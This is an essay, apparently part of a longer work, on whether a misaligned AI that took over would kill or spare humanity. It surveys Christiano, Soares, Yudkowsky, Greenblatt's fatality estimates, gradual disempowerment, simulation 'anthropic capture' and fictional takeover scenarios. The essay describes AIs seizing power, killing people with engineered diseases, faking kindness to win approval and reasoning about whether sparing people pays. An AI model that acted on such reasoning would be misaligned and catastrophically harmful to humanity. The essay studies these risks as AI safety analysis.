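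History has examples of both failures. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses hadn't become worse at pulling carts, but tractors and trucks were so much better that a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of its feed. Yudkowsky's other example is the European settlers in America, who often traded peacefully with the people they found there but also took their land, because it was worth more to the settlers than anything its owners could sell.

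*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody has to trade with people they can rob or force to work. Trade therefore can't protect the weaker side. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that an AI would trade with people who already had some guarantee against being robbed, but that the trade wouldn't make them any more secure. Maria would be fine if she owned her field and the police would defend it, but a dominant AI is by definition one the police can't stop.

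### What could ants do for us?

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that this is true for a different reason than they think. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, finding leaks in walls and chasing other insects off crops. People can't force ants to do these jobs, because they can only kill them and take their crumbs.

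Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip a small marsupial's carcass in a few weeks, which she estimates at 70 grams of meat a day, more than the weight of the crumbs from a torn-up bread roll. So a colony could probably keep a small cafeteria's floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

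A deal with ants fails because nobody can explain it to them. Ants don't know what people want or that people would give them something in return, and an ant might not remember an agreement five minutes later. An AI could talk to people, so the usual comparison of people to ants gets the most important detail wrong.

Grace admits that the comparison is too favorable to humans in another way. Ants can do things that people can't, whereas an AI with good enough robots will eventually be able to do everything people can. She thinks the AI might even keep trading with ants for longer than with us. But an AI could become very powerful well before it could do every human job, and people might remain useful in many small ways until it could.

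People and honeybees have such an arrangement without being able to talk to each other. Beekeepers give the bees hives and sugar syrup, take their honey and rent them out to pollinate almond trees. People look after bees well because no machine pollinates an orchard as cheaply. If engineers built one that did, almond growers would have no reason to pay for hives, just as carters had no reason to buy hay once trucks had replaced their horses.

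One service on Grace's list is that ants could leave our houses before we kill them. This takes no skill beyond understanding a warning, so people could do the same for an AI. But leaving helps only if there is somewhere else to go, and people would have nowhere to go if an AI wanted the whole planet.

### Losing power without a war

The dangers so far come from an AI that can ignore the law. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their future even if every AI did what its owner asked and none seized power. They think human institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them.

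Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. That gives even a dictator a reason to educate people and avoid provoking them too much, since soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, labour has received around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues say it's easy to overlook how much this dependence protects people, because nobody has ever lived without it.

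Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove the need for people through a series of individually sensible decisions. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI undercuts one that doesn't, and a country that automates its army gains an advantage over its neighbours. As wages shrink, governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which can listen less to their citizens because they don't depend on them for revenue.

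They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AIs can pay more for land and energy, as in Maria's case. Some things might still be cheap, including drugs that make people feel good and virtual worlds full of AI characters. Kulveit and colleagues liken such people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they don't understand or influence. This is the closest any of these arguments comes to the Matrix, though no machine would have planned it and nobody would need the people inside.

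Governments could respond by taxing AI and giving everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues object that this would make people depend on the government just when the government stopped depending on them. Voters could insist on their share, but companies that profit from AI would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

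People may also keep wanting other people to do some kinds of work. The economist Alex Imas argues that as people get richer, they spend more on things in which the human element matters, such as tutors who know their children or doctors who make house calls (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He expects this "relational sector" to grow enormously. He may be right, but that growth depends on customers who have money and care who does the work. If AIs control most of the spending, a human tutor can sell lessons only to other people, who may not be able to pay.

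*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could interrupt it, because workers who can still vote and strike can demand limits on AI. They would have to do so while employers still need their labour, since a strike would achieve little after that.

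The comparison with oil states also gives some reason for hope. Norway was a democracy before it found a large oil field in 1969, and it has remained one, saving much of the oil money in a public fund. Democratic institutions can apparently survive a source of wealth that doesn't depend on most citizens' work. But most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what would happen if they didn't.

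## Would a dominant AI spare people it did not need?

A dominant AI might spare people it did not need, because keeping them alive could take so little of its resources that even a slight wish to do so would be enough. Researchers disagree about whether it would have that wish, whether the creatures it kept would still be human, and whether their lives would be worth living.

### What would it cost?

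Imagine a sphere around the Sun, just large enough for the Earth to sit on its surface. All the Sun's light passes through this sphere, which has an area of 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun to the Earth, 149.6 million kilometres. The Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is its radius, 6,371 kilometres. The share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth is therefore:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

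An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose one part in 2.2 billion of its power. The same share of a $50,000 annual salary is about two thousandths of a cent.

Without the gap, the Earth would go dark, though it might not freeze. The energy an AI uses ends up as heat that it has to get rid of, and some of that heat would reach the Earth. But plants can't grow on heat without light, so people would starve unless the AI fed them.

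If an AI left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, it would give up about 174,000 terawatts, while growing food under lamps for 8 billion captives would take about 16. An AI that wanted people to survive but didn't care how they lived might therefore block the sunlight and keep them in pods.

All this assumes that the AI can build in space. For an AI confined to the Earth, 16 terawatts would be a lot, not far below humanity's total energy use today. Sparing people would take a large share of the AI's energy until it could build in space, so people would have to survive that early period.

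The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks sparing people would hinder an AI mainly by slowing it down. He made this argument in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a post on why an AI with no concern for people would destroy them. An AI that built as fast as it could would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by about a month.

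A month's delay matters to an AI that wants to settle other galaxies, because the universe is expanding and carries some of them out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies is lost each year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. That falls within Christiano's guess for the total loss from sparing humanity, between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

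### How much concern is enough?

Christiano argues that sparing people would take such a small share of the AI's resources that any small preference for or against them would outweigh its need for those resources. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100 and a billionth is $100,000. People spend far more than either amount on protecting wild places, honouring gods they don't all believe in and helping strangers. Saving the California condor alone has cost millions of dollars a year.

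Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about 50 percent, but he thinks other causes are more likely than complete indifference. AIs at war with each other might seize whatever people need, because a few days' lead could decide who wins. A weak AI might kill some people to make the rest surrender. Or an AI might want something that rules out human survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

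In a later exchange with Soares, Christiano pointed out that humans, the only intelligent species we know, devote more than a millionth of their resources to creatures too weak to demand anything. Anyone confident that an AI would not devote even a trillionth must believe it would be at least a million times less kind than we are. He argued that a preference that small would hardly affect how well the AI did in training, so training would do little to remove it. And if an AI's preferences are a jumble, as ours are, there are many chances for one of them to be kind.

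Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from accidents of our evolution that an AI wouldn't share. He says our ancestors lived among relatives, traded favours and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano replies that if so many separate things made humans kinder, kindness can't be very hard to produce. He adds that AIs have their own influences towards kindness, since they learn from the writing of kind people and developers reward them for seeming kind.

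Humans are only one species, so their kindness is weak evidence about AI, and an AI rewarded for seeming kind may learn only to seem kind. Still, Christiano only has to show that a dominant AI is fairly likely to be slightly kind, whereas Yudkowsky has to show that this is almost impossible. Yudkowsky's claim is much harder to support when nobody has seen such an AI.

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay about sunlight, in which Bernard Arnault won't send a stranger $77, doesn't settle this either. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. But he adds that if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, his fortune would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are vastly more possible uses for the money than that. A slightly generous AI might likewise use its resources on other things and never on us.

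People wouldn't be an arbitrary thing for an AI to care about, though. They would have built it, filled its training data and been the only other intelligent beings it had ever met. If it had any incidental preferences about other creatures, some of them would probably concern people.

### Something like humans

Soares answers Christiano by asking what exactly the AI would care about. In the comments on his post, he says it's moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he doesn't count that as sparing us.

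He compares such an AI to people who decide to preserve nature, but who might also want to end the suffering of wild animals or adjust the landscape to their own taste. They might end up with a beautiful park that has no frightened rabbits and no foxes. An AI that preserved humanity in this way could end up with an improved imitation and none of the original people.

When Christiano argued that an AI might care about what weak creatures want, Soares replied that there are many ways to do this badly. An AI could grant everyone's wishes in a way that perhaps only the most careful people would survive. An AI that satisfied a baby's wishes might never let the baby grow up. Soares says that if he had $5 to spend on giving all fish what they want, he would rather use it to help them become creatures that understand friendship, which the fish might not want.

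Christiano thinks most people would be more sensible. If they tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, they would try something else. They wouldn't need a complete theory of what was good for the creatures to notice that the creatures didn't want to die. An AI would find this easier than a person trying to help a fish, because it could ask us what we want.

Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. But Christiano's argument requires an AI that cares about particular people and respects their refusals. An AI that learned from people's approval might instead care about the approval itself, which it could get more reliably from creatures it had designed to give it.

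### Would anyone else pay for us?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them to trade with another civilisation. In the simplest version, the AI spreads through space and eventually meets aliens, some of whom want humans. Soares finds this plausible. One reader asked him why aliens would want us any more than the AI would, then suggested as an answer that there may be many kinds of aliens and only some of them would have to care.

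In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on. The AI kills everyone but keeps a record, and aliens buy a copy and run it for their own purposes. The digital humans in the alien zoo can then debate whether everyone really died. An AI that expected to wait a million years for customers would have good reason to prefer recordings to living people, who would need food the whole time.

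In a stranger version, even without meeting anyone, a powerful AI might suspect that it is inside a simulation whose operators are testing how it treats the people who built it. Suppose sparing people takes a billionth of its resources. The AI sees one chance in a million that it is in such a test, and expects to gain a hundredth as much as it would otherwise own if it passes. Its expected gain is a millionth of a hundredth, or one part in 100 million, which is ten times what it gives up.

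*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) defends this kind of argument, in which the machines would be unsure whether their world was real. It traces the argument to a message that Rolf Nelson posted on a mailing list in 2007. Bostrom calls the idea "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence*.

Soares has argued at length that an AI would not spare us in the hope of a reward from whoever might be simulating it. The simulators would need resources to reward the AI, and it is unclear why they would use them to save humans rather than for countless other things. The same hope of reward would also give the AI a reason to meet any other demand a simulator might make, including a demand not to spare us. Defenders can reply that civilisations that survived building AI would be unusually likely to sympathise with those that didn't. This is reasonable, but it is a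 guess about beings nobody has met and about how an AI that does not yet exist would reason about them.

### Half of humanity

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized power. On average, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, and he sees about a 25 percent chance that nobody survives.

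Both figures depend on his definitions. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them into someone very different without their consent, or copies their minds into a computer against their wishes and destroys the originals. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leaves no humans alive within 300 years.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the AIs' industry | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
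| A wish to kill or remake people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if industry doesn't wipe everyone out | 5% |

Greenblatt thinks the growth of industry would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it. But he gives an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it. He also gives a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs might be in a hurry, might be racing each other, or might never get around to such a small priority. By these estimates, people have a 68 percent chance (85 percent times 80 percent) of surviving the growth of industry.

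He also sees a 30 percent chance that the AIs have a much stronger motive and would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it. That would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 percent to 15. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which improves the odds a little further. That leaves the 25 percent in the table. He doesn't derive the 15 percent for extinction, though he notes that an AI could boil the oceans and still keep people in a shelter.

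Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to want to kill people. Humans feature so heavily in training that an AI could develop strong preferences about them, but he expects that on reflection it would want something less specific. He thinks the risk of AIs killing people during the takeover itself depends on how strong the AIs are. Weaker ones would have more reason to kill, because they couldn't be sure of winning otherwise, and their failed attempts could also kill many people. But AIs might want to keep human allies for a while.

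Together the three causes give about a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. This adds roughly another 25 percentage points to the average share of people who die, bringing it to about half.

The result depends heavily on the 85 percent. One reader who accepts the outline of Greenblatt's argument puts the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 percent. He thinks that if developers could make an AI care about people in the right way, it probably wouldn't have taken over. If we replace 85 percent with 15 and keep the other assumptions, the 68 percent falls to 12, and extinction becomes by far the most likely outcome.

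The reader also describes an AI whose slight concern for humans might be enough to spare them. It loses 1 point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would lose it 8 billion points, far more than the 1,000 it would gain from using our Sun, so it would give up the solar system to avoid killing them.

But that depends on how much else the AI could own. Suppose that sparing people means giving up a billionth of everything within its reach. If it can reach only our galaxy, with about 100 billion stars, a billionth is worth 100,000 points to it, and it spares us. If it can reach more than 80,000 such galaxies, a billionth is worth more than the 8 billion points it assigns to our lives, and it kills us. Astronomers think billions of galaxies may be within reach. An AI that places a fixed value on each life would therefore be more dangerous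 the more it could reach. Christiano's argument works much better for an AI that sets aside a fixed share of its wealth for people, since that AI would not become more dangerous in this way.

In a comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt estimated that a misaligned takeover would have a 50 percent chance of killing more than 99 percent of people, but he later lowered the estimate to about 20 percent. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He doubts that the exact figures matter much, since a takeover that killed a quarter of humanity would be just as important to prevent as one that killed nearly everyone.

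### Are we interesting?

Elon Musk hopes instead that curiosity would lead an AI to spare people. When he introduced his company xAI in 2023, he said the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued that it would want to understand the universe and would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as the Earth is more interesting than Mars. He was still making this case in late 2025, when he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that an AI should value truth, beauty and curiosity.

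The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that he likes the idea of a curious AI, but that scientists are curious about fruit flies and this is rarely good for the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and make half of humanity happy and the other half suffer so that it had a control group. It might keep people in tanks and poke at them. Even if it wanted to watch people flourish, he argues, it would eventually learn all it could and move on, as scientists did after raising colonies of contented rats.

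A dominant AI might not need living people. Alexander suggests that it would be more efficient to dissect a few thousand, learn the general principles and simulate the rest. He predicts that the AI would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and eventually take the Earth apart to build an enormous particle accelerator.

He also doubts that anyone could make an AI curious in the right way. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious, but many goals would produce that behaviour. For example, an AI might explore lost cities and the moons of Neptune because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, its easiest way to achieve that goal could be to empty the solar system, which would leave no atoms to locate.

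An AI might also value complexity. By some mathematical definitions, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare, because a computer can use the patterns in English to compress the text, and random letters have no such patterns. An AI that learned to value complexity in this sense could prefer random noise to people.

Musk's own chatbot, Grok, has shown how hard it is to instil even a simple trait. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could support them, and Grok ended up calling itself "MechaHitler". The episode shows that asking an AI for honesty can produce something quite different, but it was a failure of instructions in a chatbot, so it is little evidence of what a far more capable AI would want.

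Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan to build an AI that values truth would be deadly even if it worked. Keeping people healthy, happy and free isn't an efficient way to discover truths. An AI that enjoyed studying minds could build ones more interesting than ours. And if it valued us as relics of its own history, it might preserve our brains as specimens instead of keeping us alive.

The claim that there would always be something more interesting than humans is less certain than it sounds. Historians still study Rome even though a novelist could invent a more exciting empire. An AI that wanted to know how it came to exist could learn this only from Earth's people and records. But the records might be enough, and Musk's argument gives the AI no reason to treat the people well.

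Curiosity is also a poor fit for the machines' behavior in the film. They keep rerunning the same few years of human history, and they send Agents after anyone who does something unexpected.

### Who gets kept

Three published scenarios describe an AI that keeps humans, or something like them, after it has won. In one of the dozen futures Max Tegmark imagines in *Life 3.0* (2017), an all-powerful AI acts as a zookeeper. *AI 2027* (2025), which Alexander wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and three others, has two endings. In the one where companies and countries keep racing, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, sends drones after the survivors and scans the brains of the dead. In Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), the AI also releases engineered diseases, but a few people survive.

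| | Who is kept | How many | Why | In what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's zookeeper | Humans | Perhaps only enough to breed | They cost little and are entertaining | Safe and fed, but they feel caged |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Human-like creatures, along with brain scans of real people | Not stated | Their approval satisfies one of the AI's drives | Content, watching screens in offices and approving of everything |
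| Clymer's story | Humans | A small remnant | They cost the AI very little | In sealed habitats on a ruined Earth |

*AI 2027* describes creatures that are to humans roughly what corgis are to wolves. They are the clearest example of what Soares fears, because the AI has kept the part of humanity it was trained to please and discarded the rest. Tegmark's zookeeper AI keeps people for much the same reasons that we keep pandas or old computers. He adds that zoos suit their visitors better than they suit the animals, so nobody should expect the zookeeper to make people as happy as it could.

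None of these stories is evidence of what an AI would do, since their writers chose the endings. But they help show how much people's survival would depend on what the AI wanted to preserve. If it wanted only the species to continue, it would need to keep very few people. A rule of thumb in conservation biology is that about 500 breeding adults can maintain a population's genetic diversity over the long run, so a population the size of a large village might be enough. Only an AI that cared about the people already alive would have a reason to keep all 8 billion of them.

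The Matrix holds far more people than any of these scenarios seems to require. For example, machines acting as curators could have kept just one town.

### Is it better than dying?

Surviving in confinement would often be better than dying for the people involved. Most prisoners serving life sentences don't want to die, and people in a sealed habitat could still have friends, children and work they cared about. In the comments on Soares's post, one of his critics argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He thinks anyone who warns them of certain death ought to be right about it.

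Soares accepts that people might get a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but thinks this hardly matters compared with losing everything else they might have done among the stars. He suspects that most people would agree if they thought about it for long enough. That seems doubtful, because a parent choosing between life in a zoo and death for her child would probably care more about the child's survival than about humanity's future among the stars.

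A better reason to hesitate is that life could be terrible for the people an AI spared. When Christiano suggested that an AI might spend a trillionth of its resources on people, another participant worried that readers would picture a choice between death and a small utopia. An AI could just as well keep people for experiments, or alter them until they no longer minded anything. Greenblatt's possible outcomes include fates as bad as death or worse, and his figure for survivors doesn't mean that half of humanity would live well.

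It also matters whether people are already alive when the AI takes over. Killing people who are already alive would take away lives they want to continue. But if the AI let everyone live out their lives in comfort and nobody had any more children, humanity would end within about a century without the AI killing anyone. Whether that would be worse than breeding people in captivity forever depends on what the captives' lives would be like, and those born in captivity would have had no say in it.
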